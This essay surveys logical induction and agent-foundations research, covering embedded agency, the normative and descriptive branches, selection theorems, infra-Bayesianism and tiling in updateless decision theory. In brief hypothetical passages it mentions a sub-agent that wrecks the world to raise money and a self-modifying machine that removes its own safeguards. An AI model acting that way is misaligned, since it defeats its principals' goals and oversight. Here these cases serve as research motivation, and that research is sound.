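Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the logical induction criterion. Their proof leaves open why a reasoner should meet it, whether engineers should build one that does, and whether any existing reasoner comes close. An objection can matter to one of these questions but not another. For instance, their algorithm is too slow to be worth building, but its slowness has no bearing on whether the criterion defines good reasoning.

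### Why should a good reasoner be unexploitable?

The case for the criterion as an ideal standard is an argument about betting, which goes roughly like this:

1. A reasoner's probabilities are prices at which it should be willing to buy and sell.
2. If an efficient program can make unlimited profit at those prices while risking a limited amount, the reasoner has failed to learn a pattern that an efficient program can find.
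3. A good reasoner eventually learns every such pattern.
4. So no efficient program can make unlimited profit at limited risk against a good reasoner.

Ramsey and de Finetti's bets tested a reasoner's probabilities at a single moment. In 1973 the philosopher Paul Teller published an argument by David Lewis that extended the test to changes of mind. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 60% likely if dark clouds appear, but would lower her estimate to 40% on seeing them. A bookie sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if no clouds appear. If clouds do appear, he buys the ticket back for 40 cents. She also thinks clouds are 50% likely, so he sells her a second ticket for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if they appear. She loses 15 cents if there are clouds and 5 cents if there aren't.

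A bettor who puts two prices on the same thing can be made to lose money, but she could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The usual reply is that the bets only reveal a fault she already has. This reply also works against a reasoner that prices a sentence at 40 cents and its double negation at 50. It works less well against one that keeps pricing new theorems at 30 cents, because its prices on any given day may be consistent with everything proved so far. Unlike the bettor, this reasoner couldn't have foreseen its losses, because it doesn't know which sentences are theorems. Its fault is that it never learns from its results. The logical induction criterion therefore combines norms of consistency and learning, and the older Dutch book arguments mainly support the consistency norm.

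Garrabrant and colleagues offer an intuitive argument for the second. If an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market. This shows that an unexploitable reasoner learns all such patterns, but not that a good reasoner has to. Someone with limited time might reasonably never work out the digits of √2, and go on giving each new digit a 10% chance of being a 7. A trader who computes the digits could make unlimited profit from this person, but other questions may still be a better use of the person's time.

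No efficient reasoner can learn all the patterns. Suppose a reasoner could compute its prices for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. Let $\chi_n$ be the liar-like sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. A trader has enough time to run the reasoner's program and find the price before trading. If the price is below 50 cents, $\chi_n$ is true and the trader buys one share. Otherwise $\chi_n$ is false and the trader sells one. Either way it makes at least 50 cents. The rule that trades must vary continuously with prices doesn't prevent this, because the trader has already calculated the price and can place a fixed order. If it waits for each bet to be settled before making another, it never risks more than 50 cents, so it exploits the market.

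To meet the criterion, a reasoner must therefore compute for longer than the traders that might exploit it. Restricting the traders to faster programs gives a weaker criterion, but a reasoner only as fast as those traders would fail it for much the same reason. So the criterion is a standard for reasoners that aren't omniscient, provided they have more time to compute than the traders.

The logical induction criterion is also a very lenient standard. Some leniency is necessary, since anyone who is ignorant of a fact can lose money to someone who knows it, and it is reasonable to allow a limited total loss during learning. But the limit can be a trillion dollars, and the learning can take longer than the universe has existed. *Logical Induction* opens with Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The proof tempted Garrabrant and colleagues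 to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, and they ask how much more confident they should be. Their criterion doesn't answer this, because a logical inductor could respond to the proof by raising its probability for the conjecture a little, raising it a lot or lowering it.

The better support for the criterion is that it implies so many of the properties people wanted. A 2018 LessWrong post, *My take on agent foundations*, treats the criterion as a "necessary AND sufficient" condition for avoiding a certain kind of error, and in the comments its author compares philosophy to science. In this comparison, the list of desirable properties in *Logical Induction* is the data, and the criterion is a hypothesis that fits most of it. Another commenter objected that people have different intuitions, and that having good ones is part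 of being a good philosopher. Even if the comparison holds, the data are opinions about what good reasoning is, not observations of anyone reasoning, so a good fit is evidence for a standard.

### A specification for builders

*My take on agent foundations* treats the criterion, rather than the algorithm, as the important part of logical induction. The algorithm serves to show that something can meet the criterion, which people could not take for granted with earlier lists of desirable properties. The author expects an aligned artificial general intelligence to meet the criterion but look very little like the algorithm. The author also rejects the idea that MIRI wanted to build an AI with a decision-theory module, a logical-induction module and so on, and thinks that approach is "doomed to fail".

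This is still a design proposal of a sort, because a specification sets out what to build, though not how. The post also suggests using it as one, since people with formal definitions of good reasoning could try to prove that a particular system satisfies them, even if it contained neural networks that nobody can interpret. Such definitions might, for example, help to guarantee that each new agent stays aligned in ALBA, Paul Christiano's scheme for training a series of increasingly capable agents.

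Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that conceptual clarity was a key motivation but formal verification was not. As he understood it, logical induction was meant to help people understand good reasoning better, so that developers "aren't flying blind" when they build reasoners. Returning to Soares's comparison with rockets, he said that calculus mainly helps engineers know what they are doing at all, rather than helping them formally verify a rocket.

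Bensinger's account fits the mathematics better. Running a system can't show whether it meets the criterion, because any finite series of prices is compatible with both meeting and failing it. Examining the source code can work, as when Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their own program meets the criterion, but no general procedure could settle the question for every program. Whether a program meets the criterion depends only on the prices it produces, and Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of that kind. A neural network that takes only polynomial time each day is certain to fail, so an engineer who used the criterion as an acceptance test would have to reject every system fast enough to be useful.

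Garrabrant and colleagues had more modest practical hopes. They compare logical induction with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalises complexity. This basic method is common in practical machine learning. Logical induction suggests a variation in which the experts, like traders, only correct the combined forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues propose an experiment in which programmers would choose a narrow subject, write some very fast traders, and use a standard method such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They didn't know whether the result would reason well. If it did, that would be evidence for a design inspired by the theorem, but the theorem's guarantees would not apply to that design.

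### Permanent traps

The "necessary AND sufficient" claim in *My take on agent foundations* is about *epistemic pits*, mistaken patterns of belief that a reasoner can't escape. The post argues that a permanent pit corresponds exactly to a pattern that a trader could exploit for ever. If so, a reasoner avoids permanent pits if and only if it meets the logical induction criterion.

A reasoner can fail the criterion without being stuck in a pit, as the word is ordinarily understood. For example, a reasoner might price the new theorem on day $n$ at $1-1/n$ and see the proof the next day. A trader can exploit this reasoner because it learns too slowly, but its errors shrink towards zero and it eventually recognises every theorem.

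A reasoner can also meet the criterion while being, as most mathematicians would say, permanently and badly wrong. Nearly all mathematicians believe the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic can't prove or refute, but some logical inductors settle on a probability of about 1% or less for it. One way to build such an inductor is to add a trader to the algorithm's trading firm that has a large but limited budget and offers to sell shares in the sentence whenever they cost more than a cent. The other traders can't afford to keep buying, so the price falls and stays low. No efficient trader can exploit this, because Peano arithmetic will never prove the sentence.

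A defender could reply that a belief is a pit only if the reasoner's evidence could eventually show that it is mistaken, and that learning too slowly forever is also a pit. Both replies are reasonable, but together they redefine "pit" to mean "exploitable by an efficient trader", which makes the claim true by definition. The definition may be useful because it replaces a vague worry with a mathematical condition, but it isn't independent evidence that the condition is the right one.

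### No finite record can refute it

Some people have also hoped to use logical induction to describe reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues expected that logical inductors could already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the perfect reasoners in economics and game theory. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the logical inductor a model of a bounded reasoner and suggests improving it. One attraction is that, unlike many earlier models, it separates uncertainty about a computation's output from randomness in the output. According to the document, a predictive theory of bounded rationality would let researchers skip machine-learning experiments whose outcomes it already predicted.

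The criterion on its own can't predict the outcome of any experiment. Suppose someone claims that a machine is a logical inductor and records its prices for a thousand days. No such record could refute the claim, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a machine satisfies the criterion. The record can't do much to support the claim either, since the claim gave no reason to expect these prices over any others.

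Expected utility theory is much easier to refute as a description than logical induction is, because it rules out some choices that people might make. Someone with stable preferences who takes gambles A and D in Allais's example has violated the theory after two choices.

Claims about the infinite future can be tested if they are combined with further assumptions. "This coin will land heads half the time in the long run" is also compatible with any finite series of tosses, including a thousand heads in a row. Statisticians can test it by assuming that the tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads. If the claim were true, a thousand heads in a row would then have a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so observing them would be very strong evidence against it. A descriptive theory based on logical induction needs a similar addition, such as how quickly a reasoner's errors shrink or the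 order in which it considers traders. Specifying that order, along with the other details of the algorithm, would fix every price exactly, but no one could compute enough of the prices to compare them with a real machine's.

This is why an economist can't simply replace Bayesians with logical inductors. Suppose a Bayesian consumer initially thinks every possible rate of faulty goods from a shop is equally likely, then buys three items that all work. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next one works is $(3+1)/(3+2)$, or 80%, and the economist can use this number to predict what the consumer will pay. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine this probability after any finite number of purchases.

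Someone who can read a program's source code can use the criterion to assess it. A program that prices everything at 30 cents for ever fails, as does any program that spends only polynomial time on each day's prices. But these tests depend on knowing how a reasoner works, and so far they mostly show which programs aren't logical inductors. A real machine also stops at some point, so the criterion applies to it only if people imagine it running for ever in the same way.

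### The digits of π

A researcher who proposed in 2026 to build a descriptive theory on logical induction worried that the criterion was absurdly demanding. The researcher's example was the binary digits of π. Nobody knows how to guess the hundredth digit from the first ninety-nine, so an intelligent reasoner should presumably give "the $n$th digit is 1" a probability of one half until it computes the digit. But a logical inductor has to learn to give the right answer by day $n$.

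The mathematics of this objection is correct. In the 1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published the formula

$$\pi=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{16^k}\left(\frac{4}{8k+1}-\frac{2}{8k+4}-\frac{1}{8k+5}-\frac{1}{8k+6}\right),$$

which lets a program find a binary digit without finding the ones before it. The time this takes grows only slightly faster than $n$, so a trader can work out the $n$th digit on day $n$, and the inductor's prices have to keep up.

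But the formula also makes the requirement look less absurd. An inductor doesn't have to guess the digit from earlier ones, because it has until day $n$ to calculate it. Where there isn't enough time, *Logical Induction* gives the answer that the critic wanted. It depends on which digit the question is about:

| Position of the digit priced on day $n$ | What happens to the price of "this digit is 1" |
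|---|---|
| $n$ | It approaches 1 if the digit is 1, and 0 if it isn't |
| $2^n$ | The theorems leave this open |
| $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ | It approaches one half, if nobody can predict these digits efficiently |

The middle row is open because the traders have no known way to compute such a digit in time, but the inductor runs for longer than they do and might be able to. Traders can see the inductor's prices, and through them whatever it has worked out. The theorem about frequencies applies only if the digits look random even to traders who use those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues presumably chose the fast-growing Ackermann function so that the digits would be far beyond what the inductor itself could compute in time.

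A fairly modest program could satisfy the requirement for the digits of π, so they are a poor example of an unreasonable requirement. But as the sentences $\chi_n$ show, no efficient reasoner can satisfy it for every efficiently computable sequence at once. The critic is right that this is far more than anyone should expect of a real mind.

The example also shows that the criterion ignores the difference between understanding a pattern and calculating each case in time, since an efficient program can produce the right answers for both. A theory of intelligence should probably distinguish them. A person knows that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3 because the long division repeats, and can see this without calculating the millionth digit. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for π.

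### What mathematicians do

People are fairly good at estimating whether an unproved mathematical statement is true, and they don't do it by simulating every efficient betting strategy, as logical induction does. Abram Demski conceded this in an online discussion of logic and learning theory. He wanted to model things that people seem to do easily, such as this kind of estimation, and acknowledged that such attempts easily lead to infeasible constructions like logical induction. He thought researchers now had some idea of what doing well at the task means, but still had something left to understand, since people clearly do it in some other way.

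The history of science suggests one difference between logical inductors and scientists. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and when Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, they counted this strongly in its favour. Most of the work had gone into inventing the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that logical inductors "invent" theories only by brute force, going through every efficient method of finding patterns in turn. That is acceptable for defining a standard, but it leaves out how Einstein came up with his theory, which a description of scientists would most need to explain.

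Demski also said that logical induction had greatly improved his understanding of conjecture in mathematics. He meant conjecture as something mathematicians do, so his interest was partly descriptive. But the theory helped him by clarifying what makes a conjecture reasonable. Shannon's game tree similarly explains what chess players are trying to do, though finding out how they choose their moves also requires studying the players.

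### How far did the 2016 result move towards description?

Garrabrant and colleagues collected opinions about what a good reasoner should believe and found a condition that satisfies most of them. They used no evidence about how people or machines reason, and they mention their hope of replacing the perfect agents in economics in only one sentence, near the end of a long paper. When mattmacdermott classified logical induction as normative in 2023, he described it much as they had.

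Their result removed one obstacle to a descriptive reading. No program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic, so a theory of perfectly coherent reasoners could not be literally true of any machine. But a program can be a logical inductor, even if it is far too slow to be useful. The criterion also permits many inductors, which consider traders in different orders and assign very different probabilities early on, so it leaves room for the variety that a theory of real minds would have to explain. The researchers who took up logical induction for descriptive purposes in 2026 were interested in those differences, which the 2016 theorems barely address.

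## How did researchers come to ask what agents are?

A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not act on them. Two years after the theorem, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019, first posted online in November 2018) surveyed what else a theory of agents would need if agents are part of the world they reason about and act on. Some researchers read it as a guide to designing ideal agents and others as a starting point for describing real ones, and its wording gives some support to both readings.

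### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant introduce two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy is playing real life. She has no controller, because her choices are events in the world like any others. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and her own parts can change or break. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide what is missing into four problems:

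- *Decision theory*: how Emmy can pick the best action when she will take only one, and the others are things that never happen.
- *Embedded world-models*: how she can reason about a world too big for her to model. Logical uncertainty belongs here.
- *Robust delegation*: how she can create a smarter successor, or turn into one, that still serves her goals.
- *Subsystem alignment*: how she can keep her parts from working against her. If she wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent to raise money for it, the sub-agent may wreck the world for money.

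The 2014 agenda had already covered much of the first three.

Demski and Garrabrant ask several kinds of question without separating them. They begin by supposing that the reader wants to design an AI system, which suggests a design proposal. They describe subsystem alignment as being about "how to be one unified agent", which is advice to Emmy. But they also ask what it is to optimise goals in a physical environment and how it works, which a biologist could ask about a squirrel.

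Their *five-and-ten problem* shows why the questions are hard to separate. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of $S$. If there is such a proof, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $S$. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

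The agent should clearly take the $10, but it is puzzling how any reasoner that knows itself this well manages to do so. Demski and Garrabrant ask how real agents do it. That question is descriptive, although it came out of an attempt to define good reasoning.

They also assume that Emmy is deeply confusing, which not everyone accepts. In *"We are confused about agency"*, a February 2026 post, Cole Wyeth gives about a 65% chance that the title's claim is simply wrong. He thinks economics, statistics, learning theory and other fields already contain most of the necessary concepts, but that few people have studied enough of these fields to see how they connect.

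### Two branches

By September 2019, John Wentworth had noticed that he and the researchers at MIRI wanted different things from a theory of embedded agents. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* he says that most of them seemed to be thinking about how to design an AI, while he wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets. A designer needs only one system with very strong properties, but someone describing agents needs properties that a wide variety of them share, even if the properties are weak. Wentworth calls logical induction, for example, a major step forward for design but not much help with description, since bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors.

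The 2023 post *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* gave the two projects their names. Its author, Matt MacDermott, was then on a training programme for alignment researchers. The normative branch aims to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle. MacDermott sums it up as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI", with *Embedded Agency* as its typical work, and includes decision theory, infra-Bayesianism and logical induction in it. The descriptive branch aims to understand the agents that people come across. In its most ambitious form, it would let someone read a system's goals and its model of the world, if it has any, from the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel. People could then check whether an AI is aligned, and perhaps edit its goals.

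mattmacdermott thought that many insights from *Embedded Agency* carried over to description, but that the names of its four problems were "steeped in normative language". He proposed five descriptive problems, four of which have a counterpart in the original list.

| Problem for an embedded agent | Problem for someone describing agents | What the describer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | I/O channels | What counts as an action or an observation in a system made of atoms |
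| Embedded world-models | Internal components | Whether agents contain goals and world-models, what else they contain, and how the parts work |
| Robust delegation | Future agents | How an agent is related to its later self and its successors, and how far goals pass down the line |
| Subsystem alignment | Subagents and superagents | When agents contain agents, and when a group is an agent |
| None | Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how close those agents come to the ideal |

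The counterparts correspond less closely than the table suggests. For instance, the debate between causal and evidential decision theory matters mostly to the normative branch. Someone studying a squirrel can say where its actions begin without settling what it ought to do in a prisoner's dilemma.

The last problem has no counterpart because a designer already knows where the agent is. An ideal standard can also start by assuming an agent with given observations and actions, as Hutter's definition of AIXI does. Someone examining a network's weights can't start from that assumption, because the network may not be an agent.

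### How to find an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which MacDermott had co-written the year before, is an attempt at this last problem. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow of water as well as any plumber could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

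Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability $p=0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability $q=0.9$, and on the left if not. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70,$$

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. To test whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes how the world works, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and sees whether its choice changes too.

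| What the experimenter changes | Chance of cheese: right | Chance of cheese: left | What a mouse that wants cheese does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
| Cheese is usually on the left ($q=0.1$) | 30% | 70% | Switches to left |
| Ice usually reverses the mouse's direction ($p=0.25$) | 30% | 70% | Switches to left |
| Ice reverses direction, but cheese comes at random wherever the mouse is | 50% | 50% | Has no reason to switch |
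| Cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up | 50% | 50% | Has no reason to switch |

The mouse adapts to changes in the ice as well as in the cheese. But it ignores the ice once the mouse's position has no effect on getting cheese, so it cares about position only as a means. It also ignores the cheese's location when its choice makes no difference, so it was adapting because of what the choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that takes the results of such experiments on every variable in a system and labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals of those decisions. The experimenter doesn't have to label them beforehand.

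The definition gives odd results for machines. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their direction from whatever made them, but it makes the definition awkward for someone worried about a machine that has already left the laboratory.

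*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises other objections. The algorithm needs to know which variables are "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, but Kenton and colleagues never define the term. Essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The method is also too theoretical to apply in practice.

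Kenton and colleagues' method also depends on an ideal standard. Their proof that the algorithm labels everything correctly assumes that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there. A mouse too confused to switch sides when the cheese moves would fail the test, even if it wanted the cheese.

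### Selection theorems

In September 2021 Wentworth proposed a different way of connecting theorems to real agents. *Selection Theorems* sets out a programme for proving, roughly, that in a broad class of environments a process that selects for success will produce agents with a particular structure. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or competition for profit. Wentworth describes the structure by an agent's components, what passes between them and the outside world, and how they relate to the physical system they are made of.

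One of his examples in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* is the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who can stake any share of their money on each of a long series of bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who stakes a fraction $f$ each time has a long-run growth rate of

$$0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. This is highest at $f=0.2$, where it is about 2%. At $f=0.4$ it is slightly negative, so the gambler slowly goes broke despite the good odds. A gambler who stakes everything each time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% a bet, but has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets. In a market full of such gamblers, nearly all the survivors' money will eventually belong to those who staked about a fifth.

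The theorem describes which bettors will be left, but Wentworth points out that it gives no one a reason to bet as those bettors do. Someone who values each extra dollar equally may be right to stake everything.

A selection theorem gives a reason to expect real systems to meet an ideal standard. The older betting arguments can do this too, because they show that any strategy not equivalent to maximising expected utility does worse than some other strategy, and a process that can find the better strategy should favour it. But the conclusion depends on how well the theorem's assumptions match the actual process. Wentworth found a mismatch in financial markets, which are very hard to exploit but don't behave like a single expected-utility maximiser, because they have an internal state that nobody can bet on. He suggested that they are more like committees.

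A couple who each have a veto over moving house show the difference. If they live in the city, they may refuse to move to the coast, but if they lived on the coast, they would refuse to move to the city. Offering $100 wouldn't change either answer, so they aren't indifferent between the two. No single utility function fits these choices, but nobody can lead the couple through a series of moves that brings them back to where they started and leaves them worse off, because they make only moves that suit both of them.

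DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed *Selection Theorems* at length, liked the programme but doubted that "agent" was the right category. The classic betting theorems assume that preferences are complete, never change and don't depend on how the current situation came about, which is not true of people or markets. DragonGod worried more that some powerful systems, such as language models that have only learned to predict text, may not be agents in the traditional sense. Theorems about agents would then not apply to them, so DragonGod would instead study whatever systems optimisation produces.

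Wentworth also changed how he classified logical induction, although the 2016 theorem stayed the same. In 2019 it was his example of a result about design. In 2021 he listed logical inductors among the results that could be viewed as selection theorems, and reported that he had extended the original work to show that every logical inductor behaves like a market. Supporting the selection reading takes much more than the 2016 theorem, because real selection happens in finite time.

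### Reading a world-model from an agent's choices

The best recent result of this type comes from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. It also proves that an outsider can recover what the agent has learned by watching its choices.

Suppose a robot replaces the mouse, and an outsider wants to know how slippery the ice is without looking at it. The outsider can give the robot an either-or goal: it must try to step right 100 times, and say at the start whether it will succeed at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose the likelier option. If a step succeeds about 75% of the time, the robot should say "more" when $k=60$ and "at most" when $k=90$. The outsider can therefore estimate the success rate by finding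 the $k$ at which the robot's answer switches, which in this case is around 75.

Let $P$ be the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ the outsider's estimate. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.75$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points when $n=101$ and 2 points when $n=1{,}001$. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, its choices reveal the probability to within about 6 points at the longer horizon. But if an agent only has to think one step ahead, its choices reveal nothing useful, because it can pick the action that is better now without knowing how much better it is.

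The theorem covers every agent that is competent enough, however it was built or trained, and doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are rational. It does assume that the world is finite and always works the same way, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent never acts at random. Two papers from early 2026 relax some of these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes the name "selection theorems" from Wentworth and requires agents to do well only on average over a set of tasks. Nayebi adds that, throughout this approach, an agent can succeed without learning distinctions that its tasks never test.

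### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

The outsider in the robot example learns what information is in the robot's choices, but not how the robot stores it. A huge table listing the right answer to every question would pass the same test. Garrabrant had asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, and Wentworth took up the question in 2022. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tried to state the question precisely enough for someone to prove an answer.

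Lookup tables show that the answer is no if the agent can be any size. But an agent that receives one yes-or-no signal at each of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ possible histories, and no physical device could store a table with an entry for each. So a useful theorem would probably have to say that an agent which performs well *and* is reasonably small must contain something like goals, a world-model and a way of planning. Existing results don't go that far. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Alfred Harwood examines several theorems often summarised as "every good controller contains a model of what it controls", and finds that the basic versions may help to characterise agent-like behaviour but establish nothing about structure by themselves.

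*Ideal agent*, a page in the wiki of Altair's research group, Dovetail, suggests defining agents by how they differ from an ideal one. This makes sense because "something like a world-model" is hard to define without a perfect example for comparison. Under this approach, the descriptive branch still needs the normative one to supply that example.

Two other programmes that mattmacdermott counts as descriptive deal with different parts of his list. Andrew Critch's work on *boundaries* starts from things like cell membranes. A membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, and most of what passes between them has to go through it. If researchers could define boundaries mathematically, they might be able to say where an agent ends and what its inputs and outputs are. *Shard theory*, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed, is about where a trained system's goals come from. On this view,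 training builds up many separate influences on a system's decisions, or "shards", each active in some situations and not others, rather than simply making the system want reward. As mattmacdermott understands it, shard theory aims to understand goals well enough to guide how they form during training, a more modest aim than reading goals off a network.

### The hunt for ideal agents continued

MacDermott wrote in 2023 that one hope behind normative research, building an aligned machine by hand from a theory of ideal agency, had "fallen by the wayside" because AI was advancing too quickly. He didn't think that normative research had stopped, and LessWrong's list of posts on agent foundations includes both normative and descriptive work from every year between 2022 and 2025.

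Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who posts as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020, a year after Wentworth had distinguished ideal from existing agents and a year before he proposed selection theorems. It addresses Emmy's problem of being too small to store even one correct model of the world. Suppose she is watching a stream of bits in which every second bit is 0, and the rest come from a process too complicated for her to model. Every complete hypothesis she can hold is wrong, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning don't apply. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It is a set $H$ of probability distributions, in this case all those for which every second bit is 0, and the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

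$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

If each correct guess wins $1 and each wrong one loses $1, she will bet on every second bit, where she wins $1 even in the worst case, and decline to bet on the others. The drawback is that she will turn down an excellent bet if even one distribution in the set makes it a bad one.

Work on this theory has become more technical and closer to mainstream machine learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) is about how much such an agent must lose while it learns. Kosoy's paper on "ambiguous online learning" came out in June 2025. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), which lists Kosoy's paper in its references as part of the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, is about when a computer can run robust methods efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning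 Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) reports the result stated in its title. An agent that chooses by the worst case ought to do well in the worst case, so this result is better evidence that people can build such agents than that they should want to.

Kosoy doesn't fit neatly into either branch. In a 2019 exchange with Demski, she said that people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside, but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent *is*. That goal sounds descriptive, but she pursues it by stating what an agent should achieve and proving that some algorithm achieves it.

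### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

Demski left MIRI in 2024 but has continued to work on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

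$$\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=\$45,$$

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, and the updateless agent pays.

Before the toss, an agent that follows one of the other theories would therefore want to change itself into one that pays. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would not want to change itself, a property they call *tiling*. Tiling matters for safety because a machine that can rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards. The 2014 agenda had raised the same issue for machines that rely on formal proof, where Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities instead.

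They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. They don't find this very satisfying. An agent that has settled every decision in advance never has to trust its later self, and no realistic machine could work out all its decisions in one calculation.

Dai's earlier version of the theory makes each decision separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it treats the two choices as independent and thinks the other one is red with probability $r$, then red is worth $5r$ and green $10(1-r)$. It will press red whenever $r$ is above two-thirds, even though pressing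 green twice earns more. Demski and colleagues prove that this version also tiles if such traps never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. They then try weaker assumptions. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces logical omniscience with a condition on an inductor.

The theory was still changing in 2026. An updateless agent evaluates everything by its original probabilities, so in a sense it never learns. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, which Demski edited in May 2026, collects attempts to let the probabilities change somewhat without giving up the theory's advantages.

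In *Coherent Care*, written after *Understanding Trust*, Demski distinguishes three ways of doing decision theory: as advice to an agent, as the design of one, and as the study of agents in nature. He uses the third to argue for a norm. He says an agent in nature is a great many parts with a shared purpose. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The parts of an agent mostly don't fight each other, so he argues that good advice shouldn't set them against each other. Refusing to pay the $10 would do that, because it helps the agent that sees heads at the expense of the one that would have seen tails. A defender of causal decision theory can accept Demski's account of natural agents and reply that someone who already knows the coin landed heads has no other part to look after.

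## Can logical induction be turned into a description of agents?

In September 2026, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a LessWrong sequence about using logical induction to describe embedded agents. Vazquez Nuñez, who made the objection about the digits of π, was then in the extension phase of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. The opening post outlines two research directions and leaves the details for later posts. The first is to look for actions and goals among an inductor's beliefs about itself. The second is to look for preferences in the order in which the logical induction algorithm considers its traders.

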